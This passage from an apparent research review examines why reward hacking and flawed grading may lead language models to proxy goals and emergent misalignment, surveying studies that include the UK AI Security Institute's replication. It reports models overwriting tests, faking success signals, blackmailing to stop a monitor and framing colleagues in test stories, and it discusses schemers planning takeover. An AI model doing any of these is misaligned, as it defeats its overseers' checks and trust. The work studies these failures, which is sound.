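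It is hard to say whether 2 bits per error is a reasonable figure. An efficient code needs about 10 bits to single out one example in a thousand, and at 10 bits, memorizing an error would carry a larger penalty than getting it wrong. Neural networks can memorize individual examples, but nobody knows how much complexity this adds. Gradient descent also doesn't compare two finished goals and pick the better one. The useful part of the calculation is its structure. The intended goal incurs a penalty for every predictable error, while the grader-predicting goal incurs a single penalty for its extra complexity. Christiano and colleagues were therefore right that a favorable inductive bias could survive a small number of wrong labels, but how small depends on the strength of the bias.

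The proxy goal could also be the one with the 20-bit advantage. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may produce a proxy goal because it is simpler, faster to compute or easier to find than the intended one, even if it does somewhat worse in training. In CoinRun, "move right" is a very simple goal. For a language model that has already learned from text what approval is, "get approval" may take fewer bits to specify than everything its developers want, with all the qualifications. The proxy then has an advantage before the grader makes any mistakes, and correct grades that fit both goals will not remove it.

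Ngo and colleagues describe two more ways a model can learn a proxy goal without errors in its grades. One is spurious correlation. For example, many real tasks require resources, so training might consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. The other is fixation on the feedback mechanism, where the model learns a goal about the process that delivers reward, such as "maximize the numerical reward recorded by the human supervisor". A model that could tamper with the record would score highly under any reward function, including a perfect one. Exploiting errors may lead to this fixation, since it can reinforce a tendency to reason about the feedback process, but the fixation can also arise without them. So although errors in the grades can push a model toward a proxy goal, finding such a goal doesn't show that the grades were wrong.

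### What reward strengthens

The calculation in bits treats training as a choice between finished goals. Reinforcement learning actually makes many small changes to what the model already does. Replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary theory, gives a rough picture of this. Let p be the share of a model's behavior that follows some pattern, and s the extra reward that the pattern earns. The share changes at the rate

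dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

which means that the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p) rises by s in each unit of time.

The assistant that predicted its grader earned 100 points instead of 98, an advantage of 0.02 per task, so let s be 0.02. If the pattern starts as 0.1% of behavior, its odds are 1 to 999, and reaching 50% takes ln(999)/0.02 ≈ 345 time units. Starting from one in a million takes about 691, only twice as long. If s is zero, the pattern doesn't grow. It also doesn't grow from a share of zero, because training can't reinforce something the model never does.

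These time units are not training steps, and the result depends heavily on the update rule. If training instead follows the plain gradient of expected reward with respect to the log-odds, a rare pattern gets much weaker updates, and the same growth from 0.1% to 50% takes about 50,600 units. A small advantage still pushes training in the same direction, but training might end before it has much effect.

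*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that agents trained with reinforcement learning will not generally come to care about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He later specified that his claim concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world.

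Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The computations active in the robot's network at that moment are about trash, so the reward strengthens them. Later the robot learns that pressing the button changes its network. Turner asks why it would want to press the button, when no past reward has strengthened a desire for button presses. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would make it care about the button.

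Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced humans who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it, like the color of the doors in the red-door mazes.

This is a good reply to the bare selection argument, because motives that always earn the same reward have no advantage over one another (in the replicator equation, s is zero). But the reply depends on reward and the intended goal always coinciding, and systematic errors make them differ. In the discussion that followed the essay, one objection was that an agent would learn "complete the task" rather than "get reward" only if the two matched almost perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. If the person with the button also rewards the robot for pushing trash under a rug,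 a robot that cares only about the trash can will earn less than it could.

Even so, the robot might just learn to push trash under rugs without starting to think about reward. Turner's point then still holds in a modified form. Errors favor behavior that exploits them, but that behavior could come from many local habits, each fitted to one kind of error, rather than from a general goal of satisfying whoever has the button. Cotra partly agrees. She finds it very plausible that Alex would have motives other than reward, which arose from its training in complicated ways, and argues only that it would play the training game whatever those motives were.

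Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he withdraws an argument that reward-focused thinking could not take hold early in training because the system would not yet know about reward. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that training could strengthen. They may also have learned the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward, and may act it out.

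Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a model that cares about reward itself. Reward hacking means earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Turner argues that nearly all known cases involve unintended solutions, such as writing the expected answers to software tests directly into a program, which a model can do without caring about the reward signal. His prediction would fail if someone trained a system with ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructing it to maximize reward, and showed that it chose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself.

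A commenter on Turner's essay suggests a case in between, in which models like OpenAI's o3 have something like a drive to "solve the task", but count as a solution something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, which can include tampering with tests. The commenter doubts that o3 would take over its own reward signal, and thinks the drive is probably limited to certain kinds of coding work. A goal of passing tests by any means would still be a proxy goal. So Turner could be right about reward optimizers even if systematic errors lead to proxy goals.

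### When a general goal beats local habits

A mathematical toy model from 2026 describes when reinforcement learning would favor reward-seeking, meaning choosing actions because they are expected to score well with the grader, over local habits. It divides a model's attempts at tasks into two kinds. In some attempts the model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that, and in the rest it doesn't. In each training environment, a type of task with its own rewards, the expected reward is

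p · S + (1 − p) · L

where p is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking, S is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts, and L is the average reward of the others. S measures skill at seeking reward, and L measures local skill. The difference S − L is the skill gap.

Training can change p, S and L, and each has its own learnability, which is how quickly it responds. Suppose there is only one environment, and reward-seeking is rare at first but scores better. Training then makes it more common, but the model still makes nearly all its attempts without seeking reward, so its local skill gets most of the practice. If L catches up with S before p has grown much, reward-seeking stops spreading. The coding assistant might, for example, learn which programs pass without ever thinking about the grader.

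Training in more environments favours whatever carries over better from one environment to another. The toy model adds these transfer effects together, so if learning in one environment has a fraction c of its full effect in each of the others, training in N similar environments speeds up learning by a factor of 1 + (N − 1)c. Suppose c is 0.5 for the tendency to seek reward and 0.01 for local skills. With 100 environments, the tendency grows 50.5 times as fast as it would with one, while local skills improve about twice as fast.

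If reward-seeking has a skill advantage and transfers much better than local skills, the trained model's average tendency to seek reward passes a chosen threshold once there are enough environments. The smallest number of environments needed is called the critical diversity, and it is higher when reward-seeking is rarer before training. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments, which differed in their starting conditions and in how similar they were to each other, showed the same pattern, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred no worse than local skills.

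Turner had conceded something similar in 2022. He wrote that in a broad curriculum of mazes, sonnets and other tasks, many tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, while each reinforced its own task-specific thinking only narrowly. Cotra likewise expects that the more often a model meets unfamiliar tasks, the more it gains by working out how to maximize reward in the current one. In CoinRun, more varied levels taught the agent to pursue the coin, because variety removes goals that depend on an accidental feature of the training levels. But high reward is common to every training task, so variety alone can't remove the goal of getting it, and may help that goal spread.

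Nobody has tested the toy model against real training, and its author calls the assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Real attempts don't divide neatly into reward-seeking and everything else, a tendency to seek reward may not be a single quantity, and transfer may not simply add up. The author also assumes that improving local skill doesn't improve reward-seeking skill, which is conservative because dropping this assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

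The assumption about transfer favors the opposite conclusion. As one reader pointed out, arithmetic is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If the model's other skills are mostly like arithmetic, reward-seeking loses much of its advantage. The author proposes building small language models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, the skill gap, learnability and transfer, then comparing the results with the equations' predictions. For now, the toy model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what any particular system will learn.

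### Outside the training tasks

The remaining premise is that what training strengthened will persist in new situations. Cotra stresses that if Alex has learned to work out what earns reward in each unfamiliar training task, doing the same after deployment would be competent generalization, not a failure to generalize. She gives the same answer to researchers who are hopeful because gradient descent often generalizes surprisingly well. Gradient descent may be surprisingly good at finding models that do what would have earned reward, which isn't what these researchers are hoping for.

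Ngo and colleagues expect goals to generalize because networks can represent them with broad concepts. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. Following instructions may be a simpler goal to represent than following instructions in English, so inductive bias could favor it. But OpenAI intended the model to follow instructions. The example shows that a goal can generalize well beyond its training data, but it is not evidence that proxy goals generalize more easily than intended ones.

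Local habits are less likely to spread to new situations. An assistant that has learned to copy the answers that tests expect into its programs can't do so where there are no tests. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests that such habits may be less dangerous than general motives because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances.

Good habits might also persist. Early in training, a model is bad at cheating, so its graders catch it, and it could develop an aversion to cheating that lasts after it becomes able to get away with it. Similarly, most people who learn as children not to steal don't look for safe chances to steal as adults. Cotra finds this unpersuasive. She argues that many other tendencies, such as curiosity, would also have helped early on, so there is no particular reason to expect honesty to persist, and consistent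 rewards for deception would wear it down. She adds that a model that has read much of the internet is nothing like a child when this training starts. Her reply is weaker if graders rarely make predictable errors, because training would then reward deception less often and do much less to wear down an early aversion to it.

Cotra says her views would shift a lot if researchers showed that a model can recognize red, rewarded it for approaching red objects, correctly predicted that it would approach purple ones instead, and repeated this kind of success in many domains. This would show that they understood how gradient descent departs from maximizing reward. It wouldn't settle her disagreement with Turner, though, because he argues that even if the model approaches red objects, this doesn't tell us whether it cares about redness, the objects or the reward.

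The same problem comes up among models that do seek something like reward. Redwood Research calls the wider family fitness-seekers, because they aim at being selected by training or at something close to it. A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* aims at the reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward. A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the credit that its current action will get. In basic policy-gradient training, this credit is the return

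Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at time t, and γ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. A *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the pattern that shapes what the AI does once it is in use, and will give up reward for that if necessary.

Redwood contrasts all of these with a schemer, which earns high reward to gain influence for some further goal. A schemer has to reason that reward is useful for that goal. If that reasoning never makes a difference in training, it might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

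Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action's return then equals the episode's reward, so return-on-the-action seekers and reward-on-the-episode seekers behave identically in training. They could behave differently later. An AI can hardly take over the world with a single action, but if it regards a whole deployment as one episode, a takeover might be the best way to maximize its reward. Redwood thinks it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do in a deployment with no reward. It might act as though it could still be in training, and developers might keep training it.

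Redwood proposes telling some of these motives apart with "honest tests". Developers would give an AI real control over its own training in an isolated container, and tell it truthfully that they had done so. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to withdraw the reward later, because it cares only about reward in the current episode. Influence-seekers and most schemers would decline. The test works only if the AI believes the offer. If developers respond to a bad result by training the behavior away, the AI may learn to distrust such offers, or training may replace a reward-seeker with an influence-seeker, which the test can't catch.

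## What happens to models trained on flawed rewards

Researchers have trained language models on flawed rewards, or on examples of exploiting them, and then recorded what else the models do. Their results bear on two claims. The weaker claim is that a model learns to exploit flaws in grading as a general aim, and so exploits flaws it never encountered in training. The stronger claim is that it also starts to behave in ways that its developers did not intend and no grader rewarded.

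Suppose the coding assistant has learned that its grader never tests an empty customer list. If it starts an unrelated program by checking what the new tests leave out, that supports the weaker claim. The stronger claim gains support if the assistant also lies to an employee about something else, in a conversation that nobody grades. The argument from systematic errors predicts the search for gaps in the tests but not the lie, because lying to employees never earned the assistant points.

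How a model learned to cheat also matters. In some experiments, researchers write examples of cheating and train the model to imitate them, a method known as supervised fine-tuning. In others, the model discovers cheating during reinforcement learning, because cheating is rewarded. Experiments based on imitation can show what happens once a model cheats, but not whether a flawed reward would have taught it to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for studying how reward hacking begins, notes that earlier demonstrations typically relied on artificial help such as prompting models to hack. Many experiments fall in between, because researchers tell the model about the hacks but the model learns to use them through reinforcement learning.

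### Cheating on new tasks

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the weaker claim that, after exploiting a single weakness, a policy may learn a more general way to pursue whatever it can get an evaluator to reward.

Denison and colleagues provided early evidence for this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained their model with reinforcement learning, so it cheated because of reward rather than imitation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the cheating as spreading somewhat from relatively overt ways of gaming a task to subtler, more elaborate ones.

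Cheating on a new task doesn't establish that a model has a general aim, since an old trick may happen to work there. Marks and colleagues designed a sharper test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit biases of reward models that they had described to it, but held some of the biases out of this training. A model that aims at whatever reward models score highly should exploit the held-out biases too, while a model that learned a separate habit for each trained bias should not. Teams then audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and Wang and colleagues report that some of them found the problem and traced it to the training data. Because the researchers taught the exploitation on purpose, the experiment can show whether such an aim is possible, but not whether a flawed reward produces one when nobody is trying to.

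In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to imitate an assistant that games harmless tasks in short conversations. Many of the tasks are unrelated to computers. In one, the user asks for a haiku and mentions that its score will depend on the syllables and the number of nature words. The assistant's reply repeats little more than "tree" and "leaf". According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the fine-tuned models went on to cheat on unfamiliar tasks, including some that were more realistic than the training examples and some that involved more blatant cheating.

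Yudelson and Ivanov also ran their own experiment, which is a better test of the weaker claim because their models discovered how to cheat while being trained with rewards. They trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of coding tasks with exploitable graders, and never told the models that hacks existed. They designed the tasks so that no single trick would work on all of them, hoping the models would have to think about each grader afresh.

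GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5 both learned to cheat reliably. They overwrote tests, read the expected answers from files and printed them, and changed settings so that the tests would not run. GPT-OSS-120b also replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success, a trick that worked almost everywhere. It often wrote "let's cheat" beforehand, while Kimi K2.5 never announced that it would cheat.

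On tasks outside their training, both models attempted hacks much more often than before, and succeeded more often. In one such task, a model could speed up a computation by using more processors than the rules allowed. The trained model cheated more on this task as training went on. It mostly did so in a way the researchers had not expected, by doing the long calculations before the timed run and reusing the results during it.

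But the spread was patchy. The models would often try the first exploit they found and then stop. In a maze task, they could have searched the file system for the reward function and seen how to game it, but they rarely looked. When they did, they gamed the reward successfully. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever reward was available. They think the models instead learned many tricks and a slight preference for using them.

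The evidence supports a modest version of the weaker claim. Cheating carries over to new tasks, particularly similar ones, but these models don't seem to have made the grader's approval their goal. More training might change this. Nearly all the tasks involved software, and Yudelson and Ivanov say their training may have been too weak or too narrow. In the toy model of reward-seeking, too, training favors local skills until it includes enough different environments.

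Flawed training in one field can also distort a grader's judgments in others. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned two leading open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair labeled as better. Before this training, one of the models never preferred the harmful answer in the test pairs. After the medical training, it preferred the harmful answer in 86.0% of pairs from seven other fields, including law and home safety. After the financial training, it did so in 97.3%.

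The same reward model lost only about five points on a standard benchmark, so a developer who relied on that score might not notice the damage. The damage was more limited on open-ended questions unrelated to advice, where the model preferred the harmful answer in 16.9% of pairs after the medical training and 36.9% after the financial training. Puri and Prakash reversed every label, whereas real labeling mistakes would be mixed with correct labels. They also did not train a language model with the damaged reward model. Still, their result suggests that bad labels in one field can cause systematic errors in several others, which a model in training could then learn to exploit.

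### Conduct that nobody rewarded

The evidence for the stronger claim begins with an experiment that involved no flawed reward. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security holes the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behavior that appears after training on a narrow kind of it.

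GPT-4o learned the insecure code by imitation, and the code was harmful in itself. To support the stronger claim, an experiment has to start from something closer to ordinary cheating. Taylor and colleagues did this by removing anything harmful from their examples of reward hacking. Puri and Prakash report that GPT-4.1 still became broadly misaligned after imitating these examples, though some of the other models Taylor and colleagues tried did not. The kind of cheating also seems to matter, because the writing examples alone produced some of the effect but the coding examples alone did not.

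Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, showed that reward can produce emergent misalignment too. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with graders that rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice about health, law or car maintenance. During training, the models became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a written example of bad advice, which may contain the tone and attitude of whatever wrote it. A model could pick those up by copying. Wang and colleagues think the result with rewards suggests that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it.

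A grader that always rewards bad advice is a strange sort of flaw, however. Ordinary graders want good work and sometimes fail to recognize it. An appendix to the same paper deals with this more realistic case, using two models that cheated on programming tasks:

- GPT-4o learned by imitation, from 6,000 synthetic examples that modified or skipped the tests or wrote the expected answers into the program. The comparison model learned from examples that didn't cheat.
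- A model from the o3-mini family found the cheating under reward. Its grader failed to notice when the model changed the tests, and by the end of training the model was cheating on about 80% of tasks. The comparison model trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader, and cheated almost never.

Both cheating models scored 0% for misalignment on Wang and colleagues' main test. The test has 44 questions, and an answer counts as misaligned if it shows malicious intent or promotes something illegal or unethical.

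They did get worse on subtler tests. One measured how often the model confidently answered questions that required tools it didn't have. In another, the model could remove safety checks to make a system more efficient. The third used questions about events too recent for the model to know about. GPT-4o got substantially worse on all three, and the o3-mini model on the first two. The o3-mini model's false claims about tools became more common during training, while its comparison model's became rarer.

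This is some evidence for the stronger claim, but a model that had only become better at cheating might do the same things, since each could help it score well with a careless grader. A confident answer looks better than an admission that the model has no search tool, and removing safety checks raises the efficiency figure. To separate the two claims, a test has to give the model a chance to misbehave in a way that no plausible grader would reward.

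Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) report a stronger effect in *Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards*. According to Puri and Prakash's summary, they trained open-weight models with a language model as the grader. The models first needed brief imitation training, because otherwise they rarely produced the behavior the grader would reward. Reinforcement learning then made them more misaligned than imitation training on the same number of samples did, and rewards that seemed harmless were enough to cause misalignment.

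### The UK AI Security Institute's study

In 2025, Anthropic reported that language models that learned to hack rewards in its own training environments became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outside researchers could not tell whether this would happen elsewhere, because they lacked the details of Anthropic's training and the weights of its Claude models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute set out to reproduce the result with open models and tools.

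The researchers trained four models on programming-contest problems, after removing those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try. Olmo-7B and Olmo-32B come from a family whose whole training process is public, while GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B are open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI. The grader ran tests on each program, and a program could fool it in three ways: by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by exiting with a success signal before the tests finished, or by tampering with the file that configures the tests. The reward gave passing the tests four times the weight of formatting the reasoning correctly.

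The models learned about these hacks in two ways. In the prompted setting, the instructions described the hacks in detail and asked the model not to use them. In the document setting, the instructions didn't mention the hacks. Instead, the researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them, and then on ordinary instructions. In both settings, the models started hacking because it was rewarded, although they had already been told about the hacks. The documents alone taught the models about the hacks but rarely led them to use any.

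As a control, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. This let them distinguish the effect of learning to cheat from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

Their six tests of misalignment came from Anthropic's study, but with a stricter judge. The original judges sometimes marked gibberish or confusion as misaligned, which is a problem with small models. The new judge, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only things like clearly evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. The overall score is the average of the six tests, and the researchers also list separate rates for four of them. Two of these four are sets of questions, including those of Betley and colleagues. The other two put the model in a story where it can act, and Jose and Stastny (2026) describe their own versions of both in *Shallow Beliefs*. In Monitor Disruption, a company is about to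 install a system that would detect misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use as blackmail to stop the installation. In Frame Colleague, the model assists a trading firm and learns that the firm will expand its AI program if one more human manager breaks the rules, so it could invent a violation.

The table shows the share of misaligned responses after training. The rows for the prompted setting show the runs with the most serious misalignment, while those for the document setting show all the runs that learned to hack. The last four rows come from a third setting, which the researchers created by mistake when they used the prompts with models that had already trained on the documents.

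| Setting and model | Overall score | Betley questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo-7B, no penalty | 4.0% | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Prompted, Olmo-7B, with penalty | 4.3% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS-20B, no penalty | 4.1% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompted, Olmo-32B, no penalty | 6.4% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
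| Documents, Olmo-7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Documents, Olmo-7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Documents, Olmo-32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Documents, Olmo-32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Both, Olmo-7B, run 1 | 10.1% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 44.0% |
| Both, Olmo-7B, run 2 | 14.8% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 71.0% |
| Both, GPT-OSS-20B, run 2 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
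| Both, Olmo-32B, run 1 | 5.6% | 3.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 16.0% |

The "penalty" in the table discourages the model from drifting away from the original model's outputs. The researchers varied its strength in the prompted setting.

Most of each score comes from one or two tests. For the first document run of Olmo-7B, the four listed rates add up to 77.0%. Dividing by six gives the overall score of 12.8%, so the model must have done almost nothing wrong on the other two tests. The same calculation gives the overall score in every row. Frame Colleague, in which the model invents a crime to get rid of a colleague, accounts for 65 of the 77 points. A 65% rate is alarming, but the model doesn't misbehave everywhere.

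Comparisons with the controls gave mixed results. In the prompted setting, all four models learned to hack at most strengths of the penalty. Most of them then became more misaligned than their controls on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, but the increase was minimal for GPT-OSS-120B. In the document setting, neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack. Olmo-32B had a significantly higher overall misalignment score than its control. Olmo-7B had the highest scores in that setting, but the difference from its control was less clear because the control had also become slightly more misaligned, without hacking.

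Some of the misalignment appeared before reinforcement learning. Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B scored significantly higher on misalignment after training on documents about reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues report that Anthropic saw no such rise. For these two models, learning to cheat can't explain all of a high score at the end of training. Training on the documents may have been enough to change them.

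When Golechha and colleagues combined prompts and documents, all the models learned to hack, yet the overall scores of Olmo-7B, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-20B rose significantly. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell significantly. If learning to cheat generally made models worse, those three scores should not have risen, and the researchers call the result surprising.

They conclude that their models consistently hacked but did not always become misaligned, which seems right. The study supports the stronger claim for some models, since nothing in the programming tasks rewarded framing anyone, but it also shows that cheating doesn't have this effect on every model. For comparison, they fine-tuned Olmo-32B on insecure code, as Betley and colleagues had done with GPT-4o, and its overall score rose by only about 4 points. These models, or these tests, may limit how large an effect can appear.

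Two features of the design could have made the models look worse than ordinary reward-hacking models. In the prompted setting, the instructions forbade the hacks, so the reward reinforced disobedience as well as cheating. Exploiting a loophole that no instruction mentions would not be disobedient. The researchers also chose by hand which stage of training to test, generally just after hacking peaked.

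Another finding suggests the rates could be too low. The researchers found that telling one of their more misaligned models it was being tested reduced its misbehavior more than telling it to behave well did. They don't put much confidence in this result because the samples were small and they tried only two models.

### Later replications

Jose and Stastny published a further replication in September 2026. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. The instructions hinted at two hacks: quitting before the tests ran and writing the expected outputs into the program. As in the Institute's prompted setting, the model learned to hack when rewarded for it, but it had been told what was possible. The researchers repeated the training five times and also trained models in a version of the environment with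 the loopholes closed.

By the end of training, the models that had learned to hack did so almost 100% of the time. Their misalignment rose at about the time they began hacking, and models that never learned to hack showed no such rise. This timing makes it more likely that the hacking caused the rise.

The size of the effect depends heavily on one test, though. Jose and Stastny's score averages ten measures: eight from conversations led by an AI auditor, plus their versions of Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague. Without Monitor Disruption, the score rose only from 0.265 for the original model to 0.298 for the models that hacked. Jose and Stastny note that critics consider the kind of story used in Monitor Disruption unrealistic. The same criticism applies to part of the Institute's evidence.

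Yudelson and Ivanov, whose models had discovered their hacks without being told about them, found no such effect. They tested both models with Betley and colleagues' questions, an automated audit and the six tests from Anthropic's study, and neither became more misaligned. Scores on the six tests were about zero, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before training. The cheating didn't lead to anything worse even after they added a prompt partway through training that condemned reward hacking as terrible.

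One explanation they consider is that telling a model about reward hacking changes what the model learns from doing it. Documents or hints may group the various tricks under "reward hacking", a concept the model already associates with bad characters. A model that discovers the tricks on its own may learn each one as a way to finish a task. This would explain why the two studies that told models about the hacks found some misalignment and theirs found none. But the three studies also used different models, tasks and training methods, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

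It may also be that some models resist the effect. Reward hacking did not clearly make GPT-OSS-120b worse in either the Institute's study or Yudelson and Ivanov's. The model isn't immune to emergent misalignment, because Yudelson and Ivanov produced it in both of their models by having them imitate bad examples. For this model, at least, imitation and reward seem to have different effects, so an imitation experiment is a poor guide to what a flawed reward would do. But Jørgenvåg and colleagues found that reward had the greater effect in other models, so we can't assume that imitation exaggerates the problem.

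### A bad character or a good guess about the grader

The main proposal for why a model that cheats on tests would go on to frame a colleague is that training strengthens a character. While learning to predict text, a language model becomes able to imitate all sorts of people, real and fictional, including dishonest and cruel ones. When fine-tuning rewards a bad behavior, one way to make that behavior more likely is to make the model act more like someone who would do it. Such a person would do other bad things too, and these also become more likely because the narrow training tasks give no reason to suppress them.

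Wang and colleagues found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, most of which are inactive at any given moment. They looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's behavior changed. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

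The reasoning models provided a more direct clue. Before answering, o3-mini writes out its reasoning, which often includes a statement that it is ChatGPT. After it was trained with rewards for bad advice, this reasoning sometimes described the model as something else, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

This account leaves open why a model would change its whole character instead of learning only the one bad habit. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn the habit alone if training also penalizes departures from its original outputs. Without that penalty, the model changes more broadly. According to Puri and Prakash, the broad change fits the training data better than a narrow parameter change of the same size, and it holds up better under small disturbances. This is an inductive bias toward the broad change,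 unrelated to what the grader rewards.

Learning to predict the grader differs from taking on a bad character, because a model that only predicts its grader has no reason to misbehave when misbehavior wouldn't be rewarded. If asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it should give whatever answer it expects the questioner to like. A model that has taken on a bad character may give a villain's answer, even though a sensible grader would mark it down. Developers could catch that model with a few odd questions, but they would have more trouble catching the one that predicts its grader, because it would do well on any test it recognized.

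The experiments don't all support the same explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov's models misbehaved only where they could see or guess how to score, which fits a model that predicts its grader or has many local habits, but not one whose character has changed. The Institute's Olmo models are harder to explain that way, because they had never been rewarded for framing a colleague. But the AI in that test's story is promised a larger role, so a model that wanted influence might frame the colleague without having a generally bad character.

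The results from OpenAI's cheating models are also mixed. The toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o that had imitated cheating than in its honest counterpart, but less active than in the models trained on bad advice. When Wang and colleagues strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model sabotaged oversight more and made up more facts, but it didn't make more false claims about its tools. Strengthening a separate feature, which responds to characters deceiving one another, did increase those claims. So cheating may strengthen several dishonest traits to different degrees, rather than a single villainous persona.

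The argument from systematic errors doesn't explain why a flawed reward would lead to conduct that matches neither the reward nor the designers' intentions. If the character explanation is right, the conduct comes from what the model already associated with cheating before training rewarded cheating. Jose and Stastny gave a model a new association, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, and found that the model reasoned more in that way once it had learned to hack.

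Two graders with the same error rate could then have different effects. One might reward a trick that people write about as fraud, and the other a trick that people consider clever or have never discussed. Developers could not tell which grader they had by counting its errors.

We also don't know how often a model has to be rewarded for cheating before its character changes. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate a mix of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, when the model's answers still looked normal. Nobody has published the same measurements for errors in a reward. The results might be quite different, because a model that discovers a hack that increases its reward will use it more and more, so a flaw that affected few answers at the start of training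 can affect nearly all of them by the end.

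## Can a given failure be assigned to one side?

Rohin Shah gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a quiz with two stories about an AI that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. In both stories, human programmers check each pull request during training and always judge correctly whether it is useful. If it is, they merge it into the program and the AI gets a reward.

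In the farm scenario, the deployed AI builds human farms, where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements. In the secret-plan scenario, the AI notices that it is in training and writes useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers classified the farm scenario as outer misalignment, and almost all of them classified the secret-plan scenario as inner misalignment. But the secret-plan scenario is the farm scenario with more information. The farm scenario doesn't explain why the AI wrote useful pull requests, so the AI could have had a secret plan there too. Anyone who is sure that a secret plan makes the failure inner should call the farm scenario either inner or ambiguous.

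The answers could be consistent if people were guessing whether the AI in the farm scenario had a secret plan. If such a plan always makes the failure inner, "probably outer" is a reasonable answer only for someone who thinks a plan is less than 50% likely. One researcher commented that they had reasoned roughly this way. Shah doubts that this explains most of the answers, because he expects most people to find a secret plan fairly likely. He also considers whether people ruled out a plan because they assumed the farm story included every relevant detail. He would bet against this too, since people often describe what an AI does without describing how it reasons.

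The quiz was informal, and Shah gives no exact counts. He is less confident that researchers are confused when they have time to think, because people quickly changed their minds once they discussed it. One reader also noticed that the secret-plan story mentions the farms but not merging pull requests, so the AI may seem to have lost interest in merging them. Still, more time would help researchers only if they had a test to apply.

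### Four tests

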